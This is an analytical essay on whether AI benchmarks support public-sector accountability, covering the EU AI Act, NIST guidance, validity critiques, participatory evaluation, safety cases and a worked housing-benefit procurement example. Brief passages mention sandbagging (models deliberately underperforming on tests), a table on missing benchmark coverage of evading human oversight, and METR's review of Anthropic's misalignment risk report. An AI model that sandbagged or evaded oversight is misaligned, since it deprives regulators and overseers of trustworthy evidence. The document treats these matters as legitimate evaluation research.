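*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions two real failures: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MIDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Research on such cases often finds that officials concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. In the example, the error came before the decision, when the software misread a payslip, and the harm will depend on how quickly someone looks at the appeal.

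### What EU law asks of benchmarks

The EU's AI Act treats software that decides who can get public benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its supplier must state in the instructions for use how accurate it is and which metrics were used. The article sets no minimum score and names no benchmark, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. *The Benchmark Trap* says the Act requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked. This slightly overstates the wording, though a supplier could hardly state a system's accuracy without testing it.

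Other articles provide for accountability, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. Article 85 lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Authorities can also impose fines. The woman therefore has a right to an explanation whatever the accuracy figure is.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

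Benchmarks help to determine which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties. Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators can use benchmarks to establish whether it does. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so a developer may acquire the duties before anyone has tested the model.

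The Commission itself can also designate a model, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Most of them concern the model's size, training and number of users. One covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training and how autonomous it is. A report by the JRC, the Commission's research service, discusses adding safety benchmarks to these capability tests, in tiers.

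Saturation could cause trouble here because the definition is relative. If twenty models all score about 95% on a benchmark, each appears to match the most advanced. A regulator who relied on that benchmark might impose the same duties on a small developer as on a leading one.

The developer of a model in this category must evaluate and reduce its systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, describes how to do this. Its safety chapter lists four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code can use benchmarks, but also red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Under the code, they should also involve outside evaluators,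 with some exceptions.

The results go into a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists what the report must contain, including the company's evaluation methods, red-teaming conditions and incident-reporting procedures. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. This arrangement has all the parts of accountability that Bovens identifies, since the developer has to explain itself to an office that can ask for more information and impose fines. Benchmark scores are part of the evidence the developer gives.

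*Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* tries to translate the Act into scores more directly. Its framework, COMPL-AI, matches the Act's requirements with tests and combines the results. To test robustness, for example, it makes small changes to the wording of questions from MMLU and BoolQ and measures the effect on a model's answers. The paper proposes no thresholds for compliance, so a company can use the scores to compare its model with a rival's but can't tell from them whether its model complies.

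### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The main US guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft for technical staff who test language models. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST recommends such tests mainly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that the tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A companion NIST publication presents statistical models that often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

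Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into the reliability of AI agents to argue that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient objective for an evaluation. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and wanted NIST to take it further.

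In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published guidance on good practice, which refers readers to NIST's. The NAAIMES guidance leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. That is reasonable for a technical manual, but an official can follow every instruction and still have no guidance on what a company may do if its system scores 80%.

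NIST followed in August with a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". An agency could use it to test software on benefit claims, but would have to write the test and judge the result itself.

Other parts of US policy are less open. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that in August the government announced a framework for testing advanced models but did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework may let officials question developers, but outsiders cannot judge whether the officials ask the right questions.

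Private companies also help write the government's tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark by Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. CAISSI is the NIST centre that drafted the benchmark guidance when it was called CAISI. Companies often have expertise that a government lacks, so this may produce a better test. But Scale AI does business with AI developers, so officials who rely on the test need to be able to check the company's work.

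### Whether popular benchmarks can support these duties

Some of the Commission's own researchers doubt that benchmarks are ready for this role. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorts the criticisms into nine groups. It argues that benchmarks should meet the same demands for transparency, fairness and explainability as the models they test.

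Two problems with benchmarks are particularly awkward for regulators. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Developers usually want high scores, but they have a reason to want low ones if high scores bring extra legal duties. The other is "safetywashing", in which developers present general gains in capability as progress on safety. They can do this because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable overall.

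The team began with the paper by Raji and colleagues about the "everything" benchmark, then followed references and citations to similar work. They left out papers that only introduce or use a benchmark. The review therefore covers the criticisms well but cannot show how common each fault is. Knowledge4Policy's *AI benchmarking* (2025), the Commission's summary of the review, still describes benchmarks as widely considered an essential tool, and lists policies that might reduce the problems.

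*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) tested more directly how well benchmarks fit EU rules. It compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam, with the Code of Practice's list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) that may contribute to systemic risk. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand. The language model whose labels agreed best with theirs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the rest.

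| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
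| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to replicate or improve itself | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to do AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things. The large numbers at the top exaggerate how well the benchmarks cover those subjects. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU. The study counted them because a wrong answer could be an invention, but it could also be a gap in knowledge. Most of the 115,700 MMLU questions the study counts are extra training questions, which do not affect a model's published score.

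The study counts only 844 questions on loss of control, and even that overstates the coverage. All but 31 come under "misalignment with human intent", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them perfectly and still disobey its operators.

The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) is therefore too broad in saying that the study found no coverage of these abilities in "the entire public benchmark corpus". The study left out coding tests and specialised safety tests such as WMDP, among others. The code does not tell developers to use these six benchmarks. The study still shows that a developer cannot meet its duties under the code by reporting only the scores that usually appear in product announcements.

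Rystrøm and colleagues drew on public administration research to identify what public bodies need from a benchmark for AI agents. They concluded that it should test a series of connected steps, use realistic tasks, choose tasks that public bodies actually do, and report both cost and fairness. They used a language model to label more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all these criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported any measure of fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and one paper reported both.

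The team checked the model's labels against 54 papers that people had read, and agreement was uneven. The model labelled 27% of these papers as testing a connected process, while the human readers labelled 9%. This error makes the main finding more convincing, because no benchmark passed even though the model was too generous. But the model also recognised fewer public-sector benchmarks than people did (15% against 24%), so it may have overlooked some. A complete benchmark is unlikely to be among those, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness.

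Better coverage is not enough if the scoring is unreliable. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Caban also describes a study that compared real users in four countries with the simulated users found in many tests. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user, and agents did consistently worse for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English. If a benefits agency tested its software only with simulated claimants who write standard English, it might miss a similar gap.

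Caban suggests thinking of the losses as a product,

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3,$$

where the three terms are the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring. If these keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, at most 42% survives. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and not a theorem, and it is best to treat it that way, because researchers have no agreed method for expressing validity as a percentage. It is still a useful warning to a regulator who sees three reports that each describe one stage as fairly good.

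### An outside judgement of a safety claim

An evaluation METR published in October 2026 illustrates what a forum can add. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR gave as its main reason that the models were not capable enough, and it put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

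A model may do no harm in a test because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe or because its safeguards are reliable. The test result is the same in both cases, but the next version of the model may gain the ability, whereas reliable safeguards might continue to work. Someone has to consider what explains the result and how long that explanation will hold.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public version could not have discovered from it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is a judgement about the report's argument as well as the models.

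METR is only partly a forum, though, because it could examine the evidence and pass judgement but has no power to fine Anthropic or delay a release. It was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. An outside review can therefore be mistaken, as a benchmark can, but it includes reasons that Anthropic and others can challenge.

### Whether benchmarking is unjust

Most people who depend on a benchmark have no such access. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that this is one of several ways benchmarking is unjust. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described oppression as ordinary social processes holding some groups back, often without anyone intending it. Young identified five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking.

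Exploitation occurs when one group regularly benefits from another's work. Researchers at many universities work to raise scores on a few public benchmarks. A small team may discover an improvement, but a company with data centres and millions of customers is better placed to profit from it. Such companies also have more influence over which benchmarks everyone else works on.

People are marginalised when a system does not need them. Researchers who cannot afford to train a competitive model drop out, however good their ideas are. Languages are marginalised too. Good Swahili training text costs money to collect and does not raise a model's score on an English benchmark, so developers have little reason to buy it. Many multilingual benchmarks are translated or adapted from English ones, which often adds errors.

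The powerless take part in benchmarking but have no say over its terms. Data workers label test items according to a client's rules. Researchers can publish their own benchmarks but cannot make anyone adopt them. People who use AI models, even skilled professionals, rely on rankings that they can't inspect or contest. None of these groups has what Bovens calls a forum, where they could question those responsible and judge their answers.

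Young calls the fourth form cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's standards are treated as neutral. The toxicity tool Perspective is an example, because hundreds of studies adopted its definition of an offensive comment. Local standards then look like special cases, and researchers who use them must also show good results on the usual measure.

Branford and Kraft think this can happen even when most of the people involved want good tests and behave reasonably. They still consider benchmarking an avoidable injustice, because its harms are now well known and the leading companies have the power to change it. They take this category from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, who distinguishes injustices that nobody in particular could prevent from those that powerful agents could prevent but don't. Her example of an avoidable injustice is homelessness, which rich states have the means to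 end.

The Center for AI Safety recently adopted SWE-bench Pro after OpenAI recommended it, although many of the benchmark's tasks turned out to be broken. This supports the claim about power and suggests that a company may be able to change the standard even if it cannot improve it.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Branford and Kraft infer from developers' incentives that biased benchmarks produce biased models. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and English would dominate training data even without benchmarks because so much of the web is in English. The word "oppression" also suits some cases better than others. Young was writing about social groups such as women, ethnic minorities and the working class. Her account fits a badly paid data worker or a community whose language no model handles well. An engineer at a small company that cannot afford to compete has a real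 grievance, but it is closer to unfair competition. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that they have to stretch Young's idea of powerlessness to cover skilled professionals.

They also consider the objection that some research is unavoidably expensive. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because research has to be expensive only if the field defines progress by scores that require enormous models. Their reply is partly right. A study of how a chatbot affects one community can be cheap and valuable, but training a good general model in Swahili would cost a lot no matter how people judged the result.

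### What open tests can do for small labs and outsiders

A defender of benchmarks can reply that people without power would be worse off if there were no public tests. Buyers and reviewers would then have to rely on reputation, which favours famous companies and universities. On a public test, an unknown team can show that its method works. AlexNet, for example, came from three researchers at the University of Toronto.

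Open tests also let outsiders check what companies claim. Without a shared test, customers would have to rely on the developer's claims. Researchers could check GSM8K scores for memorisation because the original problems were public. Governments can run their own tests on models whose weights anyone can download. NIST lists 2026 assessments of two such models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

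This is a good answer to the claim that benchmarks only serve the powerful, but a weaker one to the charge of marginalisation, because only teams that can train a model can enter one in a test. Branford and Kraft add that although benchmarks are open in principle, only well-funded companies can turn a good result into a widely used product. They also doubt that public voting makes evaluation democratic. Visitors to Chatbot Arena give their opinions for free, developers use the votes to improve their models, and the voters never get to discuss what a good answer is.

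Openness also has a technical drawback, since published items become less useful as tests over time, as Esposito and Zhang point out. Publishing a test makes it easier for small labs to study, but also easier for large labs to prepare for.

*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme in which researchers and developers can have their models assessed on data they cannot see. A small lab can get a result from an official body, and its larger rivals cannot train on the questions. The programme began with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so it does not yet help someone who wants to check a chatbot. Participants also have to trust NIST to choose good questions and keep them secret.

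An open test could help the woman who lost her housing benefit. If her lawyer ran the agency's software on 200 invented claims, each with a single back payment, and it wrongly refused 60, a tribunal would have strong evidence that the mistake in her case was not isolated. The agency might then have to reopen every similar case. But the lawyer would need permission to test the software, and the tribunal would need the power to order the review.

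## Proposals for judging AI systems by more than scores

A tribunal reviews a decision after it has harmed someone. Many critics of benchmarks want people to exercise judgement earlier, when researchers design a test or a public body chooses a system. Some want benchmark makers to state the values behind a score, and others want the people affected to help set the criteria. A third group wants companies to argue their case in full, with the score as one piece of evidence. Others want to change what the research community rewards.

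### Writing down the choices

The easiest proposal to carry out is for benchmark makers to publish the choices they made and who made them. *Making Intelligence* recommends that they explain why they picked their tasks, which kinds of validity they checked, and which methods the benchmark might favour because they were developed alongside it. Conferences would ask ethics reviewers to read these explanations, and could publish lists of papers that handle the issues well. The paper's main example is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, whose team called its tasks and metrics "complex and contested social constructs" and described what it had omitted.

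*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a card for medical benchmarks that separates assumptions about the task from assumptions about how people will make decisions. Its questions can bring out assumptions that readers would otherwise miss. One question is whether the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision, as exam benchmarks such as MedQA do. In the British trial of medical chatbots, people made the final decision, and much of the models' good advice did not influence it. A hospital that read the card would know to ask for a study with patients.

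Few benchmarks are documented thoroughly. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked them against a list of what readers need to know. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the listed documentation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing information may exist in places the team's software did not search, but a buyer would struggle to find it too.

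These figures show that documentation is lacking, but not that more of it leads to better decisions. *Making Intelligence* states that nobody knows how ethics review of benchmarks affects what researchers do. Experience with model cards, the short documents that developers publish about their models, is discouraging. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) cites a finding that only 14% of them mentioned risks, and that 96% of those were identical.

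Reuel and colleagues think that forms and checklists are too much work to fill in, so their tool completes most of a card automatically from papers and public databases. This should produce many more finished cards. The tool can copy the number of test items from a paper, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down, and *Making Intelligence* treats reasons as the most important thing to disclose.

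### Giving affected people a say

Kommers and colleagues object to scoring interpretations against a single reference answer. They propose three rules for evaluating AI on cultural work. Evaluation should be iterative, with several exchanges instead of one prompt. It should include people, so that evaluators study what users and models produce together. It should also measure cultural context by asking whether a response suits the community it is for.

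Some existing benchmarks follow at least one of these rules. Kommers and colleagues cite a study in which models' "relationship building", such as emotionally validating replies, appeared only after several turns, so a single-prompt test would have missed it. Another benchmark compares what Chinese and American viewers consider acceptable in AI-generated videos. These examples show that the rules are workable, but not that following them leads to better systems.

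Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) went further and let people decide what to measure in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. In hour-long online workshops, 27 people looked at pictures of objects that matter to their communities and said what made each picture acceptable. Ten were blind or partially sighted people in the UK, and the others were from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The researchers turned the comments into short lists of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane must not have a crooked handle or the stripes of a candy cane. When GPT-4o generated its own criteria for a braille notetaker, they included a visual display, which is no use to a blind person.

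When a researcher applied the lists by hand, the verdicts matched the majority view for more than 80% of the workshop pictures. This was a lenient test, because the team had derived the lists from those same views. Participants had disagreed on a third of the pictures, and the team left out features that divided them, such as red reflective tape on a cane, so some of the disagreement is missing from the finished lists.

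The team then had GPT-4o apply the lists to 300 new pictures. Its judgements matched a human annotator's for 78% to 88% of them, depending on the object, but were too lenient for five of the six objects. The annotator rejected all 50 pictures of a racing boat from Kerala, while GPT-4o accepted 17% of them. A company that relied on GPT-4o's judgements could report progress that people in Kerala would not recognise as progress.

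Larger groups can help to set rules for how a model behaves. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and suggestions they considered irrelevant. To choose among these, the organisers used software that sorts voters into groups with similar opinions. The score of a statement $s$ is

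$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies together the chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it.

Suppose two-thirds of voters belong to one group and a third to another. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 77% support overall but scores 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group agree with scores 0.56 and ranks higher, although its overall support is only 75%.

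*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection holds only in part, since the formula allows a small group to keep a statement out. But the software found only two groups among the voters. A minority too small or too scattered to form its own group, as blind users might be, gets no such protection.

The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on those of the developer Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, but the team had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed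 with the company's rules for its models. OpenAI changed some rules where respondents disagreed, but the company decided which changes to make.

A citizens' jury gives people time and evidence before asking for their opinions, unlike a survey, which collects the opinions they already hold. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury met for five days and heard from experts, some neutral and some arguing for a position. The jurors then chose among three hypothetical systems for each of four uses. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another explained them partly and was as accurate as the expert, and the third gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

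| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Screening job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The same jurors made the trade-off differently for different uses, so a benchmark that gave explanations a fixed weight would misrepresent their views. In the case about job applicants, the Manchester jury split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. A government that held only one jury could have drawn quite different conclusions depending on the city.

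Participation changes little if nobody has to act on the result. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police camera programme in Detroit, and Oakland's law on police surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance figures and coded comments, which leave little room for the objection that an agency should not use the system at all. In Detroit, residents took part in a fully documented process that produced no change. Oakland's law gave the public more power, but its organisers saw at once that an exception for urgent circumstances might let the police avoid it.

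Pandey and Saxena chose cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so their study cannot show how common it is. But they cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects consulted people without giving them any power over the outcome.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) offers a partial remedy by turning a concern into a test that developers rerun on every new version. If claimants complain that benefits software counts back payments as monthly income, a test using 50 payslips with back payments could show whether the fault has returned after an update. This method suits complaints about how a system behaves, but it doesn't help people who don't want software to decide claims, because they are asking for a decision about whether to use it rather than a better test.

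### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that wants to operate the system writes the argument, and a regulator or independent reviewer looks for gaps in it. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The main claim about software that decides housing benefit applications might be that it wrongly refuses no more people than staff do, and that the city corrects its mistakes before anyone loses their home. The first part requires a separate error rate for refusals. The second requires evidence about refusal letters, deadlines and how long appeals take. A benchmark score could support the first part, but even a very high score would not make up for a six-month wait for appeals.

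An impact assessment is a review of who a system could harm, how badly, and what would prevent the harm. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete one before they automate administrative decisions. The results determine how much human involvement and explanation are required.

Some claims in these documents are about how a system affects its users, and a randomised trial is often the best way to test such claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials and warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI and that a developer may update the model during the trial. It also advises researchers to treat a result as evidence about one version of a system, one task and one kind of user. A safety case that cites a trial should therefore specify which version people used, and someone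 should review the argument when the developer replaces that version.

Some public bodies don't check their AI systems for harm unless someone makes them. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries report that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

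Amsterdam did much more with Smart Check, a tool that used 15 pieces of information to pick out welfare applications for an employee to investigate further. The city described the tool and its analysis of bias in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public database, and gave the journalists enough access to do their own analysis. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, citizens took part while the team was developing the tool. After a pilot, councillors held a technical session on how the tool worked, what the evaluation had found and how to determine bias. The following month, they agreed with the responsible alderman's decision to stop.

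This single case shows that a city can state its aims, test a system against them and then decide not to use it, but not which of these steps mattered most. Outside reviewers who lack the power to reject a system can still improve a decision, as METR did by giving different reasons from Anthropic's for considering the company's models low-risk.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. Having reviewers look for flaws in the argument reduces this risk, provided they have enough time and expertise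 and the company cannot dismiss them. All of this costs more than running a benchmark, which is a good reason to reserve full safety cases for uses where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Changing what research rewards

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences keep promising ideas from being lost by running several scoring systems in parallel, including one that rewards benchmark results and one that rewards novelty, and accepting the top papers from each. They would also reserve some venues and grants for work with its own standards of progress. When papers above a basic quality threshold are nearly equal, a lottery would help decide which to accept.

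Parallel scoring can change which papers a conference accepts. Suppose there is room for two of three papers. Reviewers give the first paper 9 out of 10 for benchmark results and 4 for novelty. The second gets 7 for both, and the third gets 3 and 9. By average score, the conference accepts the first two papers. If it ranks the papers separately on each criterion and takes the best from each list, it accepts the first and third, and rejects the second despite its having the highest average. Organisers would therefore have to decide how many places to give each list, and might sensibly keep some for good all-round papers.

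The argument for a lottery depends on the kind of mistakes reviewers make. If their errors were independent, choosing the paper with the higher score would still be slightly better than tossing a coin. But busy reviewers may all rely on the table of benchmark results. They then err in the same direction, and adding more reviewers doesn't correct the error. A lottery avoids this shared bias among the papers that enter it, although the bias may already have kept other papers below the quality threshold.

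There is little evidence yet that these reforms work. One journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, already judges papers on significance and correctness and does not require benchmark gains. Some research funders use lotteries, but Lotfi and colleagues report no results comparing work chosen by lottery with work chosen in the usual way. They also cite a mathematical model of scientific communities in which groups with fewer connections agreed more slowly but were more likely to reach the right answer. Lotteries would at least make it easier to study how acceptance affects what later happens to an idea, because only chance separates the winners from the losers.

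Lotfi and colleagues agree that safety research needs good metrics, but they object to using them as the main way to select research before anyone has shown that they track safety. A more modest reform would keep the scores but report how much tuning and computing power each method received. This would help reviewers see when a new method scores lower only because it is new. *Making Intelligence* notes that some language researchers have already asked for this reporting.

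### An invented procurement decision

Imagine that a city wants software to decide 10,000 housing benefit claims a year and has two bids. System A is right 95% of the time for the 90% of claimants who have regular wages. For the other 10%, whose earnings change from week to week, it is right 65% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 65\% = 92\%.$$

System A ranks above System B, which is right 88% of the time for every group. But if the city requires at least 80% accuracy for every group, it has to choose B, because A falls below 80% for at least one group.

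For simplicity, assume that every mistake is a wrong refusal. Also assume that B's refusal letters state the income figure B used, while A's give no reason. People who know the reason can point out a mistake more easily, so suppose appeals correct 60% of B's wrong refusals but only 20% of A's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Wrong refusals, regular wages | 450 | 1,080 |
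| Wrong refusals, changing earnings | 350 | 120 |
| All wrong refusals | 800 | 1,200 |
| Wrong refusals left after appeals | 640 | 480 |

Before appeals, choosing B to meet the 80% floor spares 230 people with changing earnings from a wrong refusal, but 630 more people with regular wages get one. The city might defend this by saying that nobody should face a one-in-three chance of a wrong refusal because of the kind of job they have. That is a reasonable moral argument, but someone among the 630 could reasonably dispute it.

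The city also has to justify the floor it chose, since a floor of 60% would admit both systems and one of 90% would reject both. It must also decide which groups to check, because B may do badly for a group that nobody has thought to examine. But checking many small groups makes it more likely that B will fail by chance. If B is right 88% of the time for everyone and the city tests 50 claims from a group, there is about a 3% chance that B will score below 80% for that group. With 20 separate groups of that size, B would fail at least one of them about half the time. The city therefore needs to test enough claims from each group to distinguish poor accuracy from chance.

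When the city takes reasons and appeals into account and counts only the mistakes that remain, B is better overall. The choice then no longer depends on how to weigh accuracy for one group against accuracy for another. But the correction rates are invented, and a real city would have to measure them in a pilot. It would need to check who appeals, because people who work unpredictable hours may find it hardest to attend a hearing. It would also have to decide how long a correction may take, since a successful appeal is little help to someone who has already lost their home. The British juries cared more about explanations in criminal justice than in medicine, but nobody asked them about housing benefit.

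### Minimum standards and trade-offs

The city can use a criterion as a minimum standard or as one part of a total. A rule that uses both would choose the system $x$ with the highest total

$$\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x), \qquad \text{provided that } m_j(x) \ge t_j \text{ for every } j.$$

Each $s_k$ is a quality the city is willing to trade, such as speed or low cost, and $w_k$ is its weight. Each $m_j$ is a quality with a required minimum, $t_j$.

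A total score lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the running costs of AI agents can differ by orders of magnitude, so cost belongs in the decision. But if a right of appeal were only one item in the total, a cheap enough system could get the highest total without offering one. A city that believes it owes people a right of appeal should make it a minimum standard.

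Accuracy for each group is a harder case. If the city included it in the total, B would win before appeals only if a wrong refusal for someone with changing earnings counted as at least 2.7 times as bad as one for someone with regular wages (630 divided by 230). Stating the weight makes it easy to challenge. A floor requires no such weight but can produce odd results near the cutoff. If A improved to 79% for people with changing earnings, the floor would still exclude it, even though B would then cause 630 extra wrong refusals in one group to prevent only 90 in the other. The city could examine near misses more closely and still reject a system at 65% outright.

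### Objections to stated criteria

Words like "fair" and "explained" are too vague to tell a bidder in advance what will count, but the city can turn them into specific requirements, as the workshop participants did when they described an acceptable guide cane. However, the most precise list may be the one that leaves out whatever people disagreed about. Choosing the system with the highest average is also a value judgement, and needs as much justification as setting a minimum standard does.

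*Interest groups can capture them.* System A's supplier would benefit from a floor of 60%, and System B's from a floor of 80%. The city can reduce this risk by fixing its criteria before it opens the bids and publishing who proposed each one. It could also copy the organisers of the citizens' juries, who matched the jurors to census figures, excluded people with conflicts of interest, and had an independent panel check the materials for bias. Whoever commissions a jury can still ask it a convenient question, but influence over a published criterion is easier to notice than influence over which tasks go into an average.

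*They invite box-ticking.* This happened with the Nimrod's safety case and with model cards that repeat identical risk statements. A shorter form helps, and so does a reader with the power to reject it. Rights that people can use themselves are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because claimants will notice if a city doesn't hold the hearings it promised, while a copied paragraph about risk may go unnoticed.

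*They can become targets themselves.* Goodhart's law applies to a fairness floor as much as to a leaderboard. Aspen Digital, a programme developing food-security benchmarks with practitioners and affected communities, cites a warning from international development. Many countries raised school enrolment to meet global targets, yet even before the pandemic, more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. Aspen Digital concludes that people should choose better measures and give communities more control over them rather than give up measuring.

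The supplier of System A could meet the 80% floor without improving its software by passing every claim from someone with changing earnings to the city's staff. The software would then have no low score for that group. This might work very well if the staff are quick and accurate, but not if those claimants wait three months longer than everyone else. To find out, the city would have to follow what happens to the whole group, including people whose claims the software never decides. It could also add new test cases regularly and have someone independent of the supplier read a sample of refusals, although all these checks make gaming harder without preventing it.

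If neither system met the minimum standards, officials who had already promised savings might lower the standards until one did. The rules should therefore allow the city to reject every bid and keep its caseworkers, and councillors should know before the tender opens that this may happen.
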